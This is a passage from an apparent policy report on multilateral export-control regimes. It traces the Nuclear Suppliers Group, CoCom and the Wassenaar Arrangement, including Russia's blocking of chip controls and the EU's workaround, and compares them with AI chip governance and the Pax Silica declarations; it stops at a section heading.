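Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a low-profile meeting of the most advanced exporters and a large public conference. He chose the small meeting, and its success depended on France. American officials had already noticed that suppliers might ignore the Vienna list if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards, a nuclear case of backfilling. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France.

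French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being isolated within it. Their foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for assurances, and Kissinger gave them in April 1975. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. Later that month French officials met in London with their counterparts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, West Germany and Japan.

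From the start, the consensus rule let a single government hold down the standard for everyone. Canada wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, known as full-scope safeguards. France would require them only on the goods it sold and on material made with those goods, because anything wider would impose the duties of a treaty it had rejected. By Stewart's account, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more willing to accept them if France did. Britain and the Soviet Union tried again in 1977 with a joint draft, which most delegations supported but France did not, according to a file summary in Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023).

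The guidelines that the seven governments settled in November 1975 were still substantial. Buyers had to promise to protect the plants physically and not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers would insist on IAEA safeguards for everything on a trigger list that now included know-how, and would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can yield material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

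The group did not stay secret for long. The Financial Times described its talks in October 1975, and at a meeting in June 1976 the Swedish delegation argued that the group should reveal its existence to avoid suspicion among buyers. Others replied that secrecy kept the group flexible, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). Companies also needed to know the rules to obey them. In September 1977 the members agreed to give their text to the IAEA, which published it in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254. The US State Department had been reluctant to publish the text because it lacked full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to counter talk of a secret cartel.

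### Pressure on particular sales

The guidelines exempted existing contracts, so they could not stop the sales that worried Washington most. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany had a nuclear deal with Brazil. The United States took up each case separately with the governments concerned.

Washington had a great deal of leverage over South Korea. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* told Kissinger that officials wanted to warn Seoul that its plans could jeopardise a pending American loan for its second US-built power reactor. Another memo, also in the National Security Archive, put the credits at $249 million. In September 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, demanded that South Korea drop the French reprocessing plant, and Washington added that the country could then have the Canadian reactor it wanted, according to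 The Korea Times (2008). South Korean officials asked why Japan could buy a much larger plant from France. Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the armed border with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Seoul gave way, and the National Security Archive's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Ambitions* (2017) credits French and Canadian cooperation as well as American pressure.

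The London meetings helped modestly. American talking points for the French ambassador, now in the National Security Archive, mention useful consultations on the Korean plant "both in London and in our respective capitals". The group gave suppliers a place to raise a sale with each other, but the loan and the reactor, which swayed Seoul, came from individual governments.

In Pakistan's case the United States pressed the seller, France, which agreed to cancel the reprocessing plant and told Pakistan so in March 1977. By then Pakistan was pursuing enrichment instead. The engineer A. Q. Khan had passed it centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he bought parts from Urenco's suppliers in Europe. As early as 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which control the electricity supplied to motors. Inverters have ordinary uses such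 as running lifts, but one high-frequency type suits centrifuges. No nuclear control list covered inverters at the time.

### Fourteen years without a meeting

The group held its last full meeting of the decade in September 1977. France thought further meetings would revive the complaint that suppliers were ganging up on developing countries. The new Carter administration had shifted its attention to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the administration's senior non-proliferation official, later told Stewart that the study put off the dispute over full-scope safeguards.

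Britain therefore dealt with the inverters itself. In 1978 it put them under its own export controls and approached five governments whose firms it believed made them, then six more whose firms might. Some governments introduced controls, slowly and unevenly, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Stewart thinks the group would probably have coordinated such controls if it had kept meeting, but his evidence leaves room for doubt. The Soviet Union and France would still have been members, and British officials avoided the group partly because they did not want to tempt the Soviet Union to exploit the matter in its dealings with Pakistan, and partly because France preferred informal approaches.

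The members met again in The Hague in March 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq, a member of the NPT, had bought industrial goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that was covered. France decided that year to join the treaty, which removed its reason for opposing full-scope safeguards. In 1992 the members made these safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply to any state without nuclear weapons, and adopted a second set of guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. Iraq made the problem urgent, but the chairman of the working group that drafted the dual-use rules later stressed that members had known about it for years.

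The 1978 guidelines had stayed in place throughout the gap in meetings because each government applied them through its own law. The United States and West Germany went further and adopted full-scope safeguards on their own. But without meetings, the group had no way to extend the guidelines to the goods that Pakistan and Iraq were buying.

### How the rules work

The group explains its current rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Each set of guidelines has its own control list.

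| | Part 1: trigger list | Part 2: dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 1978 | 1992 |
| Covers | Material, equipment and technology made for nuclear use | Goods and technology that also have industrial uses |
| Main condition | A buyer without nuclear weapons must have safeguards on all its nuclear activities and give government assurances | The supplier must guard against use in explosives or in plants outside safeguards |

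Each government decides on its own export licences. When one refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the others, and they promise not to approve the same transfer without consulting it first. This discourages backfilling, since a government that turns down a sale can object before a competitor takes the order. The second government may still approve the sale after consulting. Early on, members complained that the notices circulated too slowly, so the group moved to a computerised system. The 2023 chip-equipment understanding seems to have had no such arrangement for notification and consultation.

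The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork, the United States runs the information system, and Germany hosts the website. The guidelines do not let members fine or suspend one another. Rules, exemptions and new members require consensus, but individual sales do not.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons largely to a suppliers' cartel. In Gheorghe's model, one member's objection is enough to stop a transfer. But the NSG takes no collective decisions on licences, so in practice an objecting member can only try to persuade the seller.

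Since 2004 the guidelines have also contained a "catch-all" clause, under which governments control unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a clause would have covered Pakistan's unlisted inverters if officials had known who the real buyer was.

### The exemption for India

The requirement for full-scope safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade, because it would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, and Washington then asked the group to exempt India. The members granted the exemption by consensus at a special meeting in Vienna on 4 to 6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

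The exemption lets members sell listed goods to India for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, but India's military plants remain outside those safeguards. In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military plants, accept wider inspection powers at the civil ones, follow the group's guidelines and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Members report the transfers they approve and discuss them at the group's regular meetings.

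The peace organisation WILPF called the exemption a violation of the NPT and condemned American "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed it. The legal charge is debatable, because Article III.2 requires safeguards on the goods supplied, and the exemption keeps those. But at their 1995 conference the treaty's members had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, so the group set aside a standard that most of the world had accepted.

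The group also made this exception for India, whose test had led to the group's creation, and kept the general rule for every other state outside the treaty. Defenders of the exception argue that India had already built its weapons, and that inspectors now see more of its civil industry than before. But other governments learned that a sufficiently important state could obtain an exception with a powerful sponsor. The consensus rule had allowed France to keep the standard lower in 1975. Any of the six doubtful governments could have used the same rule to block the 2008 decision, but none was willing to face Washington alone.

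India has since applied to join the group. When its application came before the members in Seoul in June 2016, they agreed only to continue discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). Pakistan has also applied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both have failed because they are not in the treaty, whereas EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*, written after India passed a new nuclear law in 2025, blames China.

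The two explanations fit together. Membership of the treaty or an equivalent agreement is one of several factors that the group's members "should" consider, so the guidelines do not strictly bar India, but any government that wants to refuse can cite that factor. In June 2026 India was still collecting statements of support, including one from Slovakia reported in The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The exemption already gives India much of the trade it wanted, but membership would add a vote, and with it the power to keep Pakistan out.

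### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan has nuclear weapons, no full-scope safeguards and no exemption from the group, yet China has sold it several power reactors since joining the group in 2004. China had begun supplying reactors at Chashma, in Punjab, before it joined. When plans for a third and fourth reactor there drew attention in 2010, China said its 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States said the sale needed an exemption. China built both reactors, and later two much larger ones near Karachi. IAEA safeguards cover the reactors but not Pakistan's military plants.

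The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (May 2010) praised the group's role and said that China applied "stringent export control measures". China has argued that the rule on full-scope safeguards did not cover these sales, but never that the rule is wrong. The exception it relied on already existed. Kissinger had promised France in 1975 that no decision would be retroactive, and the 1992 decision also allowed members to honour existing contracts, though with a presumption that they would bring them into line as soon as possible. By 1994 members were already worried about Russia supplying enriched uranium and a power plant to India.

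The exception is weak because the seller decides what it covers. A framework agreement can be broad enough to include reactors that nobody has yet ordered, and the group has no body that could rule on whether a particular reactor is covered. Other members could raise the matter at meetings, but they could not stop the work.

China's sales set a more serious precedent for the group's credibility than India's exemption did. Members lowered the standard for India openly, on terms they had agreed and could monitor, whereas China's sales showed that a member could act on its own reading of the existing standard. Such sales needed nobody's consent, so they could be repeated without any diplomatic effort.

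### Did the group slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Gheorghe compiled the suppliers and buyers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, seven did so by 1974 and two between 1975 and 1990. North Korea did so later, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed. Gheorghe attributes the drop to the group acting as a cartel, which stops buyers from playing suppliers off against one another for looser conditions. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* supports the general idea, finding that states are more likely to build nuclear weapons if they have received sensitive assistance or have the domestic capacity.

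The figures do not isolate the group's effect. The NPT took effect only five years before the group began, and American threats over loans, reactors and alliances continued alongside both. Gheorghe argues that the cartel worked because relations between the superpowers had improved, but better relations may also have slowed the spread of weapons in other ways. She does not examine why states want nuclear weapons, so a fall in demand could explain part of the pattern.

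Her figures are also limited to whole facilities. They leave out trade in components, which Pakistan and Iraq used to get round the controls. The fall in plant sales is therefore good evidence that suppliers stopped selling plants, but weaker evidence that they stopped buyers from building them.

The record of individual programmes is similarly mixed. South Korea gave up its French plant, mainly under bilateral pressure. Pakistan lost its French plant but built a bomb with enriched uranium instead. The publisher's summary of Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* describes Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that faced disciplined suppliers. That is partly true of both, but West Germany's contract with Brazil stayed outside the 1975 guidelines, and it took a war to uncover how far Iraq had got.

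The group seems to have both added to the treaty and depended on it. France joined the group in 1975 and the NPT in 1992, so for 17 years the group's guidelines were the main standard that France, one of the biggest suppliers, shared with the others. The group also covered technology from the start and dual-use goods from 1992, neither of which is in Article III.2 of the treaty. But it could not agree to require full-scope safeguards until France had decided to join the treaty. Those safeguards are IAEA inspections, so the group's most important condition would be meaningless without the agency. The group's slides for the 2026 treaty conference describe export controls as a complement to inspections (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

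### Chips compared with centrifuges

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item that the group controls. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The comparison is rough, because a step in chipmaking can involve many separate machines and a nuclear item may be a single valve. Still, the difference is large and affects how many governments have to agree. Britain approached 11 governments about one type of inverter, while the Dutch and Japanese governments together have jurisdiction over every maker of immersion DUV machines. A smaller club also has fewer members who can block a decision.

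Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. A state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments would first give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, then track who held it and carry out random audits. As with the trigger list, buyers would accept inspection in exchange for supply.

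Several conditions that helped the nuclear suppliers are missing for AI, including an established basis for inspections. In 1975 the governments in London could require IAEA safeguards because the agency already existed and its inspectors knew what to measure. AI has no comparable treaty and no agreed standard for what makes a model safe. Belfield acknowledges that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build. Until then, a chip club can refuse to sell or set conditions written by its own members.

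With AI chips, civilian demand is also harder to separate from dangerous uses than it is with nuclear technology. Nuclear suppliers can sell a power reactor and withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants, without which the buyer cannot make material for a bomb, and few countries need such plants for electricity. The same AI processor can run a hospital's software or help train a dangerous model, and almost every country wants it. Belfield proposes regulating only very large concentrations of chips. He assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, changed that.

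The nuclear group also included both superpowers from its first meeting in April 1975, and the Soviet Union helped draft the safeguards proposal two years later. China, by contrast, is the target of the chip controls.

The group is also slow to update its controls. It agrees changes to its lists every year but sends them to the IAEA for publication only every three years, and each government chooses whether to act when changes are agreed or when they are published. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security was still writing changes agreed in 2005 into American law. Such delays do less harm in a field where old equipment stays useful. The 2025 change to the dual-use list concerned the temperature range of turboexpanders, machines that cool gas. AI computing capacity, by contrast, multiplies many times over within one three-year publication cycle at the growth rate Epoch AI measured.

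The Nuclear Suppliers Group still agrees on small changes to its control lists with Russia and China as members. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that all the main export control regimes made small updates to their lists in 2025, although Russia vetoed several additions in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

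## Why did the Wassenaar Arrangement stall, and what is replacing it?

The Wassenaar Arrangement stalled because its members can change its control lists only by consensus, and since 2022 Russia, a member, has blocked new controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers. The United States, Japan and much of Europe have instead added those items to their own lists, often in nearly identical words.

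### CoCom and the Toshiba case

Wassenaar's predecessor was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Western governments formed in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. It had no treaty. Delegates met privately in Paris, and each government applied the committee's decisions through its own law. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country, including China, had to ask the committee for an exception, and any other member could veto the request. A 1951 law also let the United States cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc.

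The veto worked only if governments knew what their firms were selling. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controllers. The exporters described the machines as a simpler model that needed no exception, so CoCom never considered the sale. In late 1985 an employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the story became public only in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

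CoCom could not punish a firm or a government, so it relied on access to the US market to make defection expensive. Some members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and a 1988 law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. The law also barred both parent groups from US government contracts for the same period. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports.

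### What changed in 1996

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Western governments wanted Russia inside CoCom's successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia and Ukraine, and has 42 today. It is meant to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods wherever they occur, whereas CoCom targeted a bloc.

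The new members also gave up the power to stop each other's sales. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that they have no equivalent of CoCom's veto. Members instead tell one another about their arms transfers and the dual-use exports they approve or refuse. Under the founding document, a government that approves a sale another member refused in the past three years should tell the others within 60 days. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, promise to consult before approving such a sale. A Wassenaar member that refuses a sale may not learn that another country has backfilled it until the licence has been granted.

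Wassenaar kept the consensus rule for changing the control lists and admitting new members, which governments decide at an annual plenary. One member can no longer block another's sale, as it could under CoCom, but it can block a new control. Russia, which has the most reason to do so, is now a member.

### How Russia blocks a control

Wassenaar's meetings are confidential, so the evidence about who blocked what comes from other members. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) says only that Russia "is reported to be hampering" new controls in Wassenaar and two other regimes. SIPRI now directly attributes the failure to agree on several items to a Russian veto.

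Russia can block new controls without voting against them. A delegation that wants more time to examine a proposal can enter a study reserve, and there is no consensus until it lifts the reserve, so a government can veto a proposal indefinitely without giving a reason. The EU member states' *Declaration on the Temporary List of dual-use goods*, which is undated and does not name Russia, describes a "broad consensus" in favour of new controls and says that "instrumental use of technical study reserves" was holding them up.

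The blocked items appear in *Technical Proposals*, an annex that seems to belong to the declaration. The main ones are:

- immersion lithography machines with the best overlay, tools for deposition and etching, and masks and protective films for EUV machines;
- the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side;
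- AI processors, and computers that contain them;
- quantum computers with 34 or more quantum bits (qubits), along with some of their cooling systems and electronics;
- metal 3D printers that monitor and correct their own work, and coatings for very high temperatures.

Members still agree on less contentious matters. At the most recent plenary on record, in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. These changes are useful, but they leave out nearly everything that has made export controls a political subject since 2022. South Korea holds the chair for 2026, and the next plenary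 is due in Vienna in December.

### Who can join, and who cannot be made to leave

The same rule has frozen the membership since India joined at the end of 2017. Montenegro, a NATO member, began its bid about ten years ago and says it meets every formal condition. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that attributes the delay to Russia. A member that the European Commission did not name has blocked Albania, and Serbia is reportedly waiting too.

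Expelling Russia is not a practical option. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, written in late 2024, explains that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and that creating or using one would require the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia. Russia has good reasons to stay, since membership gives it status, a way to keep the arrangement from turning against it, and a veto over controls that would hurt its economy. Other members might also object to an expulsion, which would leave a "minus several" arrangement.

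China has never applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to a diplomatic source in Vienna cited in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 article from the South China Morning Post. Joining would require the consent of all 42 members, and the source expected Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan to differ on admitting China. China did apply in 2004 to join a sister regime, the Missile Technology Control Regime, which did not admit it. China's foreign ministry has since accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the existing regimes into "a new COCOM".

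If China were admitted, Western governments would face a second member with a strong interest in blocking chip controls. Keeping China out also has a drawback, because Wassenaar's criteria for listing an item include whether countries outside the arrangement also supply it, and members may relax a control on something that has become widely available. As China makes more of the listed technology, members have more reasons under that criterion to shorten the list.

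### Matching lists

Governments could respond to the blockage without leaving Wassenaar, because its lists set a minimum and any member may control more under its own law. The Netherlands and Japan did so with chipmaking equipment in 2023. According to CSIS, France followed in February 2024, Britain in March, Canada in June and Italy in July, mostly with controls on quantum computing and semiconductors. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan then expanded their controls on three successive days in September.

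The American rule of 6 September 2024 gave other governments a reason to match it. The Commerce Department began to require licences for a new set of technologies, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and gate-all-around know-how. It also created an exception that lets exporters send an item without a licence to any country that Washington has recognised as having an equivalent control on it. CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 eligible countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. Eligibility is decided item by item, so if a country controls quantum computers but not a particular chip tool, the exception covers only the quantum computers.

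The exception works without any joint decision. If a government adopts a control and the Commerce Department judges it equivalent, trade between the two countries becomes easier. No agreement gives governments rights they could lose by doing nothing, but the companies of a government that does nothing wait for American licences while competitors in exempt countries do not. CSIS warned that Washington might again extend its own rules abroad if partners failed to match them, as it had done to ASML in October 2023.

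### How the EU got round the veto

The EU had a harder legal problem. Its common list is binding in all 27 member states, but the Commission may change it only in line with commitments that those states have accepted in the international export control regimes. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the Commission believes it cannot adopt uniform controls independently of those regimes, except on surveillance technology. Russia could therefore hold back updates to the EU list by blocking consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

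On 23 May 2025 the EU member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the arrangement as a whole had not adopted them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) treats these commitments as sufficient grounds for adding the items to the EU's common list. The regulation took effect on 15 November 2025, after the European Parliament and the Council had had two months to object.

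The member states' declaration on the blocked items probably records these commitments. By its own terms, the declaration creates no legally binding rights or obligations, but the regulation that followed binds every exporter in the EU. It is debatable whether a commitment that Wassenaar has not adopted belongs to the regime, and a company that lost a large sale would have a motive to raise the question in court.

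Combining Wassenaar's own decisions with additional commitments by member states began as an exception for the EU but is becoming routine. The Commission announced a second such update on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update covers more AI processors, equipment for inspecting EUV masks and machines that clean single wafers. It took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

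### Agreement by copying

The lists resemble each other because governments work from the same drafts. A member proposes a control in Wassenaar, and experts from the other members refine the wording. If Russia then withholds consent, the text has no official standing, but every delegation has a copy. Each government can put it into national law whenever it chooses, without signing anything.

Several numbers in *Technical Proposals* can be traced to earlier national controls. The lithography entry has the same three conditions as the 2023 Dutch order, including the constant of 0.25 in the formula for the smallest printable feature and the overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres. The quantum entry starts at 34 qubits with an error rate of no more than one in 10,000. Spain used the 34-qubit threshold in a national list in 2023, and Britain and the United States adopted it in 2024.

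The entry on AI processors seems to have come from Washington. It measures a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers. The annex proposes to control chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more and gives two examples that it says reach this threshold. One performs 375 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 375 × 8 = 6,000. The other performs 150 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives only 4,800.

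That second result is the threshold in the American rule of October 2023. The drafters apparently started from the American text, raised the limit, and corrected one example but not the other. The annex still contains visible edits, so the final EU wording may differ. But the slip suggests how a control can pass from one country's regulations into another's without an agreement between them, and how the two versions then diverge. On this measure, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 would need an American licence but not a European one.

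| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Matching national lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 Western allies | 42 states, including Russia and India | None; each government acts alone |
| Can one government stop another's sale? | Yes | No | No |
| Can one government stop a new control? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How governments learn of each other's decisions | Requests for exceptions went to every member | Members report refusals | Published lists, but no common reporting of refusals |

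### Rescue or replacement

Many of the governments involved say they are repairing Wassenaar. Japan described its national controls as a supplement to the arrangement, and Norway argued that controls depend on as many countries as possible introducing the same ones. In their declaration, the EU members promised to keep promoting the blocked items in Vienna until everyone agrees. SIPRI found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle any of the regimes. On this view, Wassenaar still does the technical drafting, and national lists only remove Russia's power to block the resulting texts. If Moscow's position changed, members could adopt the texts quickly because most would already be applying them.

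The workaround may instead remove the reason to negotiate in Wassenaar at all. A government has little need to make concessions to the other members if it can adopt a control through national law and have its main partners copy it. Countries that follow the official list may also fall behind. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. Such countries can copy a single public text when Wassenaar adds an item, but they have to choose a version when a dozen governments each add it separately. The pressure to choose one then comes from Washington rather than from an international body. Taiwan matters most here because its foundries make the majority of the world's contract chips.

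The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU complained that smaller firms struggle with conflicting national rules, and the Confederation of Finnish Industries blamed a rise in uncoordinated decisions on the difficulty of updating the Wassenaar list. Because goods move freely within the EU, exporters could avoid one member state's licence requirement by shipping a product through another that did not control it. More than half of the member states had added their own controls to the common list, and the Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork". Article 10 lets other member states copy such controls but does not oblige them to.

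The EU's 2025 update closes part of this gap, since one binding entry now covers all 27 countries. National lists remain, however, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The proposed lithography entry also covers overlays only up to 1.50 nanometres, so the two older ASML models that the Dutch added in September 2024 would remain only on the Dutch list.

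The evidence so far fits a division of labour better than either reading alone. Wassenaar keeps the older list, which its members still revise, and the matching lists cover the newest technology. This division is tolerable while the contested part is small, but that part grows with each annual update and contains the items governments care about most. The second reading therefore becomes more plausible every year that Russia's position stays the same.

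### A new regime, or the old one

The phrase "Wassenaar minus one" has had at least three meanings since American and EU officials took it up in January 2024: expelling Russia, founding a new body without Russia, or leaving the arrangement in place and coordinating outside it. Governments have settled on the third, mainly because it requires the fewest decisions.

Some industry groups wanted more. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 German and European engineering companies, asked members to apply the proposals discussed in Wassenaar whatever Russia did. Two Swedish technology and defence associations called for a separate EU regime. Digital Europe, the technology industry's lobby in Brussels, called for expert groups on individual technologies and suggested that the EU coordinate with the United States to avoid unilateral restrictions.

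CSIS reports a longer-term proposal for "mini-regimes" on the model of the G7, which would bring in suppliers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Few countries supply each step of chip production, so a group of those countries could decide faster and share more information than Wassenaar's 42 governments can. A regime organised by sector could also base its standing membership on who makes the goods, which would fill a gap in the current system. South Korea was not among the 11 countries eligible for the American exception in 2024, although its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan belongs to neither that group nor Wassenaar.

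European governments have been wary because a club of chip suppliers would look like it was aimed at China, and Beijing could retaliate against their trade. National rules that don't single out a country let these governments avoid openly targeting China, and a formal chip regime would take that cover away. Their reluctance dates back to at least 2000, when William Reinsch, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, was the American official in charge of export controls. He told a Senate hearing that year that the advanced economies in Wassenaar saw China as "an important market, not a threat".

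Dissolving Wassenaar would also leave legal gaps for parliaments to fill, because many countries' laws refer to its lists. It includes India and Turkey, which would not be obvious members of a Western chip club. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" with weak oversight, so a list that outsiders copy voluntarily is worth keeping. China is one such outsider, and its justice ministry says that some of the dual-use goods China controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list.

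## What have these states agreed on AI so far, and what would a safety agreement add?

The states that control chokepoints in the AI supply chain have agreed to protect it and invest in it together, but not on any safety conditions that frontier AI developers must meet. Their main joint project is Pax Silica, a series of political declarations that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Several researchers have proposed that governments also use these chokepoints to promote safety, by supplying advanced chips only to countries or companies that follow safety rules.

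### The Pax Silica Declaration

On 12 December 2025 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired a summit in Washington at which seven governments signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*. They were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the governments that announced the initiative. The Netherlands, which licenses ASML's machines, did not sign until June 2026, and Taiwan was not among the first seven signatories either.

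The signatories call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". They want to work together on every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They also want to reduce excessive dependencies and protect investors from dumping and overcapacity. The governments use soft verbs throughout: "encourage", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend". In the passage closest to export controls, they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government keeps whatever policy it already has. The text contains no control list or threshold and does not name any country.

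The Pax Silica governments published their full text, but it requires no change to anyone's licensing and contains little that a government could break. By contrast, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan kept their 2023 understanding secret, but it led to specific changes in Dutch and Japanese licensing.

The think tank CEPA makes a related criticism, that the commitments are vague and the criteria for joining are unclear. It grants that most founders hold some part of the supply chain, such as chemicals and optics in Japan and critical minerals in Australia.

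### Growth, and a statement on AI opportunity

India signed Pax Silica in New Delhi in February 2026, during an international AI summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interprets this as a sign of how far American policy had changed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, had put India in a middle tier of countries that could buy advanced chips only under licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Carnegie sees Pax Silica as a way to spread American technology among partners and thereby contain Chinese technology.

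Ten more countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in the week of a second Washington summit on 25 June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, named the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the new participants. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

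By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. In June, Tao had put the number of member countries at 24.

The wider membership makes sense for securing supply, since Kazakhstan has minerals and much of the cargo passes through Panama's canal. But neither country could stop chips from being made by refusing to cooperate. The interests of the 25 members also diverge more than those of the three governments in 2023, though this has caused little trouble so far because the members have not had to vote on anything.

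At the June summit, the State Department also presented a separate text on AI policy. Its official title is *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, though the news agency IANS called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). By August, 35 countries had signed it, more than had joined Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, signed the statement without having been admitted to Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

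The statement is the closest these governments have come to a shared view on regulating AI, and it favours light regulation. They support "policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment", and they hope to expand access to compute and jointly export their AI technology. MLex summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg had expressed a similar view in February, telling an audience "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", as New India Abroad reported.

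A government could sign the statement and still require safety tests at home, since the text does not limit regulation. But if it asked the other governments to make chip licences depend on such tests, they could cite the statement as a reason to refuse.

### The San Francisco Declaration

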